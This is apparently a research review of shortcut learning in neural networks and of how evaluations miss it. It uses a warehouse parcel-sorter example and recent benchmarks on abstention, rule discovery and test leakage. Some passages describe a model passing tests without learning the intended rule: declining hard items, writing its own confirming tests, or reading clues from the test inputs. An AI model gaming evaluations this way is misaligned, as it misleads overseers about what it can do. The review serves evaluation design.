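Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the rule itself, and whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels that the rule doesn't predict well. Leaving out the randomness that no rule can remove, the total length is

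L + N · E

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training items, and E is the average number of extra bits per label. A simple rule has a small L. A more accurate rule has a smaller E, which matters more as N grows.

If the warehouse log contains no exempt foreign parcels, E is zero for both the shortcut and the intended rule. The shortcut has the shorter description, so it is the better choice however long the log becomes. If instead a fifth of parcels are foreign, and one parcel in 1,000 is foreign with all five certificates, using origin alone takes about 0.009 extra bits per parcel. If the intended rule takes 50 more bits to describe (an arbitrary figure), it becomes the better choice after about 5,500 parcels, of which only five or six would be exempt.

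Marty and colleagues tested this idea by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, which was the intended feature, or its colour, which was easier to learn but less reliable. With little data, they relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In another version, the images had small watermarks that predicted the label very well but came in many patterns that the networks had to memorise. More data first helped these networks learn shape, then led them to rely on the watermarks instead.

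The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the configurations. But the researchers estimated L for each feature by measuring how quickly a network learned that feature on its own, so the result shows that the speed at which networks learn features separately predicts which one they will use when both are present. It doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

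### Networks trained on generated patterns

The difficulty of each pattern a model could use is hard to judge in photographs. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues avoided this problem by generating images from known rules in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations* (2024). A cellular automaton starts with a row of cells in random states, and a fixed rule sets each cell in the next row based on the cell above it and that cell's neighbours. The researchers applied the rule 223 times and stacked the rows to make images of 224 by 224 pixels.

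The networks had to distinguish these images from copies with shuffled pixels. Shuffling keeps the proportion of each pixel value the same, so the networks could not tell them apart by overall brightness and had to use the relations between nearby pixels.

The researchers measured the difficulty of a family of rules by

S = (1 + k) · ln(s)

where k is the number of neighbours that affect a cell and s is the number of states a cell can have. With two neighbours and two states, S is about 2.08. Three well-known convolutional networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, learned such rules easily but began to fail as S approached 10.

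To study shortcuts, the researchers put two patterns side by side in each image. Either pattern was enough to tell a generated image from a shuffled one, but one was usually harder to learn. They used 18 pairs, with S ranging from 3.47 to 18.02, and trained the networks on 8,000 images for each pair. The two patterns divided the space equally in some images and 80 to 20 in others.

GoogleNet's accuracy was close to what it would have achieved by learning only the easier pattern, whichever side that pattern was on and even when the pattern filled only a fifth of the image. The other two networks behaved similarly. When the two patterns were about equally difficult, GoogleNet did worse than it would have on the easier pattern alone.

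A separate experiment tested how much of an image a network needs to learn a pattern. The researchers shuffled everything outside a central square and included no competing pattern. As the square shrank, accuracy fell steadily for harder rules but hardly fell for easy rules until the square had almost disappeared, so a network can learn an easy pattern from a very small area. However, the smallest area in which an easy pattern competed with a harder one was 20% of the image.

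Lei and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks cannot avoid shortcut learning, but their evidence is indirect. Every test image contained both patterns, and both indicated the same answer, so a network that had learned the easier pattern and part of the harder one could have achieved a similar score. To check this, the researchers would have needed images in which the two patterns indicated different answers. The study also leaves out newer designs such as vision transformers.

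### A held-out score of 0.85 that fell to 0.23

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* used a task in which researchers could change the input and be certain that the right answer stayed the same. The model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The researchers calculated the model's 59 input features from 500 sampled points and the function's value at each.

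Both algorithms consider only whether one point is lower than another, not how much lower. Stretching the scale of values unevenly without changing their order therefore leaves their search exactly as before. The study's method is called the Rubber Ruler Test because it is like measuring a landscape with a ruler that stretches. Stretching changed 23 of the 59 features but did not change the measured performance of either algorithm on any of the 240 test functions.

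The training set had 100 versions of each of 24 standard functions, and the held-out set had ten other versions of each. The researchers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Features the model received | R² on held-out functions | R² after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| All 59, calculated from values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
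| All 59, recalculated from the ranks of the values | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both sets of 59 | about 0.85 | at most 0.25 |

A researcher who chose a model by its held-out score would pick one of those that did worst after stretching. Giving the model both sets of features did not help, although the rank-based features alone were enough for a score of 0.66. The model still relied on the values, which gave better predictions on the original functions.

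Doubling the ordinary training data didn't help much either. For models that used the values, R² after stretching stayed at or below 0.27. Adding stretched copies of the training functions raised it to at least 0.53 but lowered R² on the original functions by 0.06 to 0.11. The stretched copies helped because, with them in the training set, the irrelevant features no longer predicted the label.

Methods based on decision trees showed the same kind of drop, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. However, the study's direct evidence comes from only one pair of algorithms and 24 functions. When the researchers accounted for the choice of those functions, the comparison with the 36 unchanging features became inconclusive. None of the models could make useful predictions for a function that was entirely absent from training.

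### Word matching and rule recognition in language models

Testing may also show that a model doesn't depend on an obvious shortcut. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance. Each question describes the conditions that triggered an alarm, such as a temperature above a limit, and most ask what a technician should check. The questions come from 118 rules that engineers wrote.

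A model might choose the option that shares the most words with the question. A simple program that picked the option with the most similar text scored 52.7%, compared with 73.6% for the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the number of options increased to ten, the program scored 38.9% and beat 14 of the 29 language models.

To test whether the leading models were matching words, the researchers found words that appeared in both the question's conditions and exactly one option, and replaced them with a placeholder. This affected 60.4% of the questions, and the others served as a control. Four leading models lost an average of 2.13 percentage points and kept 96% to 97% of their original accuracy. On the control questions, accuracy changed by 0.05 points.

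If the models had depended heavily on shared words, their scores should have fallen more on questions with more of them. Scores fell 4.02 points on questions with two shared words but only 1.53 points on those with three or more. Word matching seems to have contributed little to these models' scores. The control covers only exact words, though, so a model could still match synonyms.

The same study found signs that models might use a different shortcut, recognising the general form of an engineer's rule and recalling a suitable action without checking the conditions. The benchmark has about 44 questions of the main type for each rule. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules was 0.222, compared with the 0.07 expected if every question were equally difficult. Models may recognise some rules and not others, or some rules may simply be harder. Only 7.3% of the combinations of model and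 rule had all questions right or all wrong.

The researchers got more direct evidence by reversing the comparisons in the conditions, so that "greater than" became "less than", and adding "None of the above" as an option. The original action no longer followed from the conditions, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63.4% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" for more than 24% of the questions. Models may be reluctant to choose that option in general, which would account for some of the result. But a model that was checking the conditions would probably not give the same answer so often after they were reversed.

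### Whether the fault lies in the model or the data

Many researchers describe shortcuts as failures of the model. Others regard them as reasonable conclusions from data that never separated the two rules.

In the parcel example, the data are the obvious place to look for the fault, since none of the 80,000 training parcels contradicts the shortcut. If the manager had wanted to inspect every foreign parcel regardless of certificates, the log would have been the same, and the sorter's rule would have been correct. No learning method can determine from the log which rule she wanted. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly notes that models learning to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds receive images and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

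Marty and colleagues argue that even when there is some evidence against the shortcut, there may be too little to justify a more complicated rule, so a learner that prefers the shortcut is behaving rationally. The Rubber Ruler Test also supports the view that data matter, since stretched training items improved the model while additional ordinary items hardly helped.

Evidence that the model itself is biased towards shortcuts comes from experiments in which the data favoured the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues generated 3,200 training items with a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so 85% of the time, but they made the shortcut 64 times stronger in the input. They then compared each network with the best possible classifier for those data. That classifier also uses the shortcut somewhat, so they counted only reliance beyond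 that level as bias.

The networks relied too heavily on the shortcut, and deeper networks relied on it more. In a related test with two equally reliable features, a network with linear units was less biased than networks with the usual nonlinear units. They were trained on the same data, so the data contained enough information for a less biased result. But the best dividing line in this task was straight, which suits a linear network. On a different task, being limited to straight dividing lines could be a handicap.

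Using a simplified model of very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks lack the bias, while a common kind of nonlinear network has it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same kind of theory but finds that shortcut features can dominate the output of linear networks too. The results may differ because the two studies define such features differently, so it is too early to attribute shortcuts to nonlinearity alone.

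Other experiments show that a network's design affects which feature it uses, even when the data favour neither. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck. Either half was enough to give the right label, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digits. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar images and changed only the activation function, the calculation each unit applies to its input. This made the network rely more on one half or the other.

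The two sides are mostly describing different situations. If the two rules agree on every training item, something else determines which one the model learns, and its makers can call the result a mistake only because they know something the data don't show. If the data favour the intended rule and the model still relies on the shortcut more than the data justify, the learning method is at least partly responsible. The makers can act in both situations, since they choose the data and the method. This doesn't settle how many labels they would need to separate the rules.

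### Whether larger models rely on shortcuts less

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that, in earlier experiments, Shah and colleagues tried larger networks, combinations of several networks and other standard remedies, but the predictions still didn't depend on the photographs. It also reports an analysis showing that the strongest components of trained networks do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore learn information about a harder feature that its predictions don't reveal.

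A large model also has more capacity to memorise exceptions. Suppose the warehouse log contains three exempt foreign parcels. A large network could memorise those three and inspect every other foreign parcel, which would give it a perfect training score without learning the intended rule. The 2024 survey gives this as a reason why models with more capacity than they need can be more prone to shortcuts.

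In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small networks on parity rules, which depend on whether a count is odd or even. Transformers handled wrong labels better than plain fully connected networks but had more trouble learning complicated rules, even when those rules predicted the label very well. In one comparison, a transformer with twice the width, 30 times as many training examples and twice as many training steps was less accurate than the smaller version.

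That result doesn't mean larger transformers are generally worse. The larger one went through its examples only about 21 times, compared with 320 times for the smaller one, and Paren attributes its lower accuracy to slower learning. When he increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the effect weakened but did not disappear. The transformers also had about 35 times as many adjustable values as the plain networks and used different training settings, so comparing the two designs doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

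There are reasons to expect large pretrained models to do better. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on varied data needs less additional information to describe a complex rule, so it can adopt that rule with fewer examples. They did not test this. In DiagnosticIQ, the leading models lost little accuracy when the researchers removed shared words. When the number of options rose from four to ten, the strongest models lost about 19% of their accuracy, while some others lost more than 60%.

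Current models still use shortcuts in other settings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 verified misleading patterns. Even the best models at the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped models handle patterns they had not seen before but reduced their overall performance.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models can link a sentence's grammatical structure to a subject area and rely on that link to do well. The study describes its evidence for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because it could not confirm that either model was trained on the dataset containing the link. It did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

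None of these studies of current models varied model size while keeping the training data and method the same. Stronger models are usually larger, but they also have better data and more training, so comparing strong and weak models can't isolate the effect of size. Models with higher scores also don't always rely less on shortcuts. Of the first three models that De Silva and colleagues tested with reversed conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the original benchmark and was also the most likely to keep its old answer.

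## How the choice of items lets a model pass

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a held-out test when the data contain no inputs that would expose the shortcut. It can also pass when the data contain such inputs but they don't count towards the score. Models partly control which inputs count when they may decline questions or write their own test cases. Evaluators control the rest of the selection, and the way they construct a test can reveal the rule it was meant to check.

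### Declining the hard items

Suppose the warehouse lets its sorter pass a parcel to a member of staff instead of deciding. *Coverage* is the share of items that the sorter decides itself. If it gets C items right and E wrong out of N, then, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026),

coverage = (C + E) / N

error among answered items = E / (C + E)

The shortcut of inspecting every foreign parcel gets 1,008 kinds of parcel right and 16 wrong. If the sorter keeps the shortcut but declines to answer on the 16 exempt foreign kinds, it scores 100% on the kinds it answers, at 98.4% coverage.

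*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory behind this to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading off mistakes against refusals.

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, so an evaluator can set a threshold and treat any answer below it as declined. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) moves that threshold from 0 to 1 and plots the error among answered items against coverage at each step. The result is a *risk–coverage curve*. For the shortcut, its shape depends on where the sorter is confident:

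| The sorter's confidence | Error at 100% coverage | Error at 98.4% coverage | Error at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest on the 16 exempt foreign kinds | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated to its mistakes | 1.6% | about 1.6% | about 1.6% |
| Higher on all foreign kinds than on domestic ones | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

In the last case, declining makes the sorter's record worse, because the sorter declines domestic parcels it would have got right and still makes all 16 mistakes.

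#### When declining is honest

Declining can be the right result for the warehouse. If the sorter hands the 16 exempt kinds to staff, they can read the certificates and let the parcels through, which keeps the promise to those senders. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a wrong answer is worse than declining to answer, and that accuracy rankings encourage guessing. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. An accuracy ranking puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

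Of the questions each model answered, the newer model got 54% wrong and the older model, o4-mini, got 76% wrong. But the newer model answered 48% of the questions and o4-mini answered 99%, so these figures don't show which model would be more accurate if both answered the same share. If o4-mini had answered 48% and kept all its right answers, half of its answers would have been wrong, slightly fewer than for the newer model. If it had picked which questions to answer at random, about 76% would still have been wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares error at matched coverage, by adjusting one system's threshold for answering until it answers as many questions as the other.

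A score that ignores how many questions a model answers can put a very weak model first. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In September 2026, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model can bring it close to zero by declining to answer almost every question. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

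#### When declining hides a missing part of the rule

A manager who hears only "100%" can be misled. At the depot where a fifth of arrivals are exempt foreign parcels, the same sorter covers only 80% of arrivals, and staff still have to handle every parcel that the exemption was meant to speed up. The sorter has no working rule for those parcels, and it may not have learned exactly which parcels are exempt. A sorter that declines every foreign parcel with four or more certificates also makes no mistakes, but it declines 96 kinds of parcel, 80 of which need inspection.

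Evaluators have to choose how to score a declined item. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that overall accuracy counts it as wrong, while a hallucination rate counts it as right. The sorter that declines the exempt parcels gets an overall accuracy of 98.4%, the same as the shortcut that answers everything.

A third possibility is to pay 1 − τ for a right answer, charge τ for a wrong one and give nothing for a declined one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the average of these payments:

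U = ((1 − τ)C − τE) / N

A model that has probability p of being right scores p − τ on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above τ. The evaluator sets τ high if mistakes are serious. With τ = 0.9, the shortcut scores 0.084, the shortcut that declines the exempt parcels scores 0.098, and the intended rule scores 0.100. These scores rank the three as the manager would, but the small gap between the top two makes it easy to overlook the missing exemption.

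#### How well language models choose what to decline

How well a model chooses which questions to answer depends on the questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and used the result as a measure of confidence. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this measure gave Qwen-7B an error rate of 27.1% at 80% coverage (when it answered 80% of the questions), compared with 36.9% using the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. With errors limited to 10%, coverage rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simple sum of log probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

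Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that often had no good answer because they rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made the models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Those models are now more than a year old.

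*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 newer models on 524 items. On five of the six tasks, the model answered each item, then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the share of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws, so a model that keeps all its answers, or withdraws them all, scores 0.

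Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a difference of 39.4 percentage points. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on each of the five tasks, even though it got every item right on four of them. More accurate models were often worse at choosing which answers to withdraw. Excluding R1, GLM-5 ranked first in accuracy but ninth on this measure, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth in accuracy but second on this measure. Part of that reversal could be noise, because accurate models make few mistakes, which leaves little data for estimating how often they withdraw wrong answers.

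*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion study of the same data, checked whether models' decisions to keep or withdraw answers carried any information about whether the answers were correct. For four models, they did not. Of the other 16, 14 were significantly more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, but the average correlation across the 16 was only 0.18, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. The study emphasizes the contrast between the two groups, but three of the four models were placed in the first group partly because they withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones, which all but guarantees a negative correlation. The 0.18 average is therefore more useful than the contrast. Another limitation is that each model took the test only once.

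The six items in the battery that reveal the most about shortcuts come from a task about generalising from made-up words, and Cacioli designed them to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept all six answers and bet on every one. Similarly, a sorter trained on a log without exempt parcels has no reason to be less sure about a foreign parcel with five certificates. A model can avoid mistakes by declining items it finds difficult, but it may not decline an item that a shortcut makes look easy.

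An evaluator can address these problems with little effort by reporting coverage next to the error rate, which shows that items are missing, and listing the declined items, which shows which ones. If the list consists of foreign parcels with five certificates, the manager will see the gap at once. She can also forbid declining during the test, as exhaustive classification does, and allow it again once the sorter is in use.

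### Test cases that confirm the guess

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and told them that the triple fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" every time. All of those triples fit both rules, so the person can discover the mistake only by trying a triple that fits one rule but not the other, such as 1-2-3.

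Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 got the rule right with their first announcement and 21 eventually got it right, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). The 6 had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it. For those whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

It is tempting to conclude that one should always test cases outside the current guess, but Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that the right test depends on how the guess is wrong. Suppose a model is trying to work out which parcels the warehouse inspects:

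| Guess: inspect ... | Compared with the intended rule | Parcels that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| foreign parcels with no certificates | too narrow | some that the guess lets through |
| all foreign parcels | too broad | some that the guess inspects |
| heavy foreign parcels | partly overlapping | some of either kind |

Wason's participants tended to be in the first row. The parcel shortcut is in the second, so domestic parcels can never refute it. Only 16 of the 512 kinds of foreign parcel refute it, so a random draw of 20 foreign kinds would include none of them slightly more than half of the time. Foreign parcels without papers would never refute it, however many were tested.

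If the warehouse used the 20 parcels the model chose as the test, the shortcut could easily score 20 out of 20. The same can happen when a programming agent writes the tests for its own code. Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024) draw this connection in *WILT*, an earlier benchmark based on Wason's task, because the models they tested explored edge cases badly. Benchmarks of this kind avoid a false pass by checking the final guess independently. They measure how often a model's own choice of tests leaves it with the wrong rule.

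In BBQ-Bench, which Wu, Zhang and Zhang published in January 2026, models have to identify hidden functions by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. One function takes a string and moves its alphabetically lowest letter forward by one place in the alphabet, its second lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings that were already in alphabetical order. In such strings, the second lowest letter is also the second from the left, so the model concluded that the shift depended on position. It tried an unsorted string only near the end of its 20 queries, and then overlooked that the output contradicted its conclusion.

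#### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with categories, partly because the original task is probably in language models' training data. A player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to discover that the rule is "animals". The three examples always come from a narrower category than the rule, in this case vertebrates, so the player's first guess is usually too narrow. Each turn, the player proposes three new items, states the guess it is testing and learns whether the items fit the rule. It has 20 turns and may announce a rule at any point. Twelve models each played 100 games.

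| Model | Rules found | Tests that agreed with the model's guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% | 27.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68% | not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning | 41% | between 66% and 82% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 12% | not stated |

Across the 12 models, those that ran more confirming tests found fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78). However, the model playing each game also supplied the feedback, in a separate role, and sometimes gave wrong answers. Human checks found that most models gave correct feedback between 85% and 95% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the player's testing strategy, models were not noticeably less successful in games with a detected feedback error.

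Bertolazzi and colleagues say this willingness to test items outside the guess is the primary driver of success. They built their games around guesses that are too narrow, which favours such tests. Strong models may also be better at both choosing tests and thinking of rules. In failed games, players often moved to guesses that only partly overlapped with the rule. Some guesses were about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a", and at least one spelling guess appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games.

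#### Telling models to look for counterexamples

An experiment that changes the strategy is better evidence than a correlation. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions on a version of the number task with 45 turns. One was for the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to work out two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

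The study reports that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These figures fit the table's results for the six systems that reason at length before answering. The other five averaged 19% without instructions, 25% with the first instruction and 13% with the second. The instructions also made most of the reasoning systems write more per turn, so extra deliberation may explain part of their gain.

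Success also depends on more than testing strategy. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Models can learn the habit of looking for counterexamples. After training on its own outputs from the "opposites" instruction, the small model Qwen3-8B did better on the number task without being told to look for them. It also got better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. When it was told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of one set of competition problems, up from 33% before the training.

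#### Eleusis and overconfidence

Choosing good tests is of limited use if a model stops testing too soon. In February 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published a benchmark based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. A secret rule decides which cards a player may add to a line, for example "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks". On each turn, the model plays one of the 12 cards in its hand and learns whether the rule allows it. It must also state its best guess at the rule and how confident it is, and it may formally announce the guess.

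A game lasts at most 30 turns. A model loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong announcement. The benchmark first covered 12 models and later 15, and each model played three games on each of 26 rules. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0 and Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT 5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of its games but came fifth, because it waited an average of 4.6 turns to announce the right answer after finding it.

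Announcing a rule immediately saves one point if the rule is right and loses two if it is wrong. If the rule has probability p of being right, the expected gain is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model can use this threshold only if its confidence is accurate. When models stated 80% confidence, their guesses were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT 5.2 Pro was the exception, and its stated confidence was close to its real success rate. Most models partly made up for their overconfidence by waiting to announce a rule until they claimed to be 80% or 90% sure.

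The figure of 20% may exaggerate the problem, because a correct announcement ends the game, while a model with a wrong rule can keep stating it with high confidence, and each of those turns counts toward the figure. The study also doesn't examine whether the models chose confirming cards, so it is evidence about when they stop testing rather than about which tests they choose.

To check a guess, the benchmark has another language model translate it into code, and a program compares that code with the secret rule on all 52 cards at every step of 100 simulated continuations. The guess passes only if the two agree every time. If the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, "only red cards" also passes, because no black card can ever follow and so the two rules never disagree in that game.

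### Clues in the make-up of the test

A test's inputs can also leak information, even if their labels stay hidden. BBQ-Bench had this problem. It has 20 hidden functions, ten on numbers and ten on strings. In each round, a model submits queries, writes notes of up to 300 words and then predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs. It succeeds if all its predictions in a round are right. Otherwise it gets another round, up to a limit of 20 or 30. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 92.5%.

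One function returns 1 if a string contains "ab" and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.1 saw two examples, "jav" with output 0 and "pabee" with output 1, and its leading guess was that the function involved repeated letters. Then it saw the test inputs and suddenly switched to the right rule. Wu, Zhang and Zhang infer that it noticed how many of the test strings contained "ab". They report similar reasoning in many other transcripts but don't give a count.

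The clue is hard to avoid when one label is rare. About 0.6% of random five-letter strings contain "ab", so a random test would include almost no positive cases. An evaluator who wants a useful number of positive cases has to add them, and a model can then detect that one pair of letters is far too common. In the warehouse, a random list of 100 kinds of parcel would contain one or two exempt foreign kinds on average. If the manager includes all 16 to be sure of catching the shortcut, a sorter that can read the whole list has strong evidence that foreign parcels with five certificates are special.

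GPT-5.1 did reach the intended rule in this example, so its pass was correct according to the labels. But the pass is weak evidence that the model can find a rule through its own experiments, which the benchmark was meant to measure. The clue also complicates the comparison with people. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 beat twelve first-year MIT students on the same tasks, but the students submitted written descriptions of the function and had no test inputs to learn from.

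Wu, Zhang and Zhang suggest that future versions ask for the function itself, as code or as a description. An evaluator can then run the code on any inputs. This works well for checking whether the model has discovered the rule, but a model may describe a rule correctly and still not follow it when it labels items. To test the labels themselves, the manager could show the sorter one parcel at a time, with no chance to revise earlier answers. She could also add decoys, such as an equally surprising number of heavy, fragile domestic parcels. If the test contains every kind of parcel exactly once, the sorter can't learn anything about the rule from the choice of parcels.

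#### Tests with only clear cases

Evaluators can make the opposite mistake and leave out the inputs that would reveal the shortcut. A manager who writes test items from memory may think only of ordinary domestic parcels and of foreign ones with no certificates. The shortcut gives the right answer for all 528 kinds of parcel in these two groups.

*WILT* shows that a model's score can depend heavily on whether the test includes less obvious cases. Models could test up to 30 triples of numbers before guessing the rule once. Banatt and colleagues counted a guess as approximately correct if it captured an important part of the rule but failed on edge cases, such as x < y < z when the rule was x ≤ y ≤ z. Llama 3.1 405B found 8 of the 50 rules exactly and another 9 approximately. An evaluator who tried only clear cases might have credited it with as many as 17.

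Those two rules differ only when neighbouring numbers are equal. If each number is from 1 to 100, the rules differ on 10,000 of the million possible triples, or 1%. A random test of 100 triples would miss the difference more than a third of the time, and a person choosing "typical" examples such as 3-7-20 and 9-4-1 would miss it every time. Including a few ties solves the problem, as long as there aren't enough to reveal their purpose to the model.

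#### Items chosen by earlier models' results

Benchmark makers often remove questions that existing models find easy, because those questions no longer separate good models from better ones. For example, the benchmark in Li and Huang's *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) began with 3,000 questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. After testing six models, Li and Huang removed 508 questions, including 477 that all six had answered correctly. Without changing any answers, the deletions lowered the score of the leading model, Kimi-K3, by three to four percentage points, to 75.56%. Li and Huang warn that the remaining set is not an independent test, and they keep the original for comparison.

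Selection of this kind can help a new model with a different fault. Suppose all the sorters that the trade association has tested so far use the shortcut. The association deletes the parcels that they all got right, which leaves the 16 exempt foreign kinds. A new sorter makes the other mistake, stopping domestic parcels with all five certificates. It gets 16 out of 16 on the reduced test, and the older sorters get 0. On the full population, they all score 98.4%.

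Developers also select items this way on purpose. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes safety tests built around cases that OpenAI's earlier models had not handled well, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. Such a test is good for checking whether a known fault persists. To also catch new faults, an evaluator can keep a random sample of the deleted items in the test and report those results separately. In the warehouse, a random sample of 174 of the 1,008 deleted kinds would include at least one of the new sorter's mistakes about 95% of the time.

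## Classifying every input in the population

A test on selected items can miss a shortcut because the selection leaves out the inputs that would expose it. When the population is small enough, an evaluator can leave nothing out. In exhaustive classification, she reveals the correct labels of a few items and requires the model to label all the others:

1. She lists every input on which the intended rule should hold, before she sees any of the model's answers.
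2. She works out the correct label for each one.
3. She fixes the model, its settings and the wording of its instructions.
4. She picks a few items at random and reveals their labels. These are the feedback items.
5. She asks the model for a label for every other item. The model may not decline any, and a missing answer counts as a mistake.
6. She scores the unrevealed items apart from the revealed ones. If she reveals more labels during the test, only the answer that the model gave before seeing the label counts.
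7. She writes out the items that the model got wrong and looks for a description that they share.

She needs separate scores because a model can copy the revealed labels without learning anything about the rule. If she revealed 900 of the 1,024 parcel labels, a sorter that stored them and guessed the rest would get about 94% of the population right, but only about half of the 124 unrevealed kinds.

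### The parcel shortcut on all 1,024 kinds

Suppose the manager reveals 20 kinds of parcel and none of them is an exempt foreign kind, which happens in 73% of random draws. A sorter that inspects every foreign parcel then gets 988 of the other 1,004 kinds right, or 98.4%. Adding the 20 revealed kinds gives these counts for the whole population:

| | Should inspect | Should let through |
|---|---|---|
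| Sorter inspects | 496 correct inspections | 16 needless inspections |
| Sorter lets through | 0 missed inspections | 512 correct passes |

The counts alone don't identify the fault, because the sorter that wrongly stops domestic parcels with all five certificates has the same four counts. To tell the two apart, the manager needs the list of mistakes. She can start by counting how many of the shortcut's 16 mistakes have each attribute:

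| Attribute | Mistakes with "yes" |
|---|---|
| Foreign | 16 of 16 |
| Each of the five certificates | 16 of 16 |
| Each of the other four attributes | 8 of 16 |

All the mistakes are foreign parcels with five certificates, and they vary freely in everything else. She then checks every kind of parcel that fits this description. There are exactly 16, and the sorter got all of them wrong. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 13,440 descriptions that fix six attributes and leave four free, but about 6 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 kinds of parcel, so 16 kinds chosen at random would match one of those descriptions about twice in 10³¹ tries.

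The manager now knows both what the sorter does and how often it is wrong. But the result doesn't show that the sorter learned badly, because none of the 20 labels concerned an exempt parcel and nothing else in the feedback suggested an exemption.

Mistakes don't always fit one neat description, and a description is harder to find by eye when there are more attributes. Programs that simplify logical formulas can help. One of them, Espresso, typically finds a compact formula for a set of inputs, though not always the shortest. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) use it in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* to learn rules from partly filled tables. A manager could also apply it to a list of mistakes.

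### Comparison with held-out tests and benchmarks

| | Held-out test | Benchmark | Exhaustive classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs the model labels | A random part of the collected data | A published list | Every member of the population |
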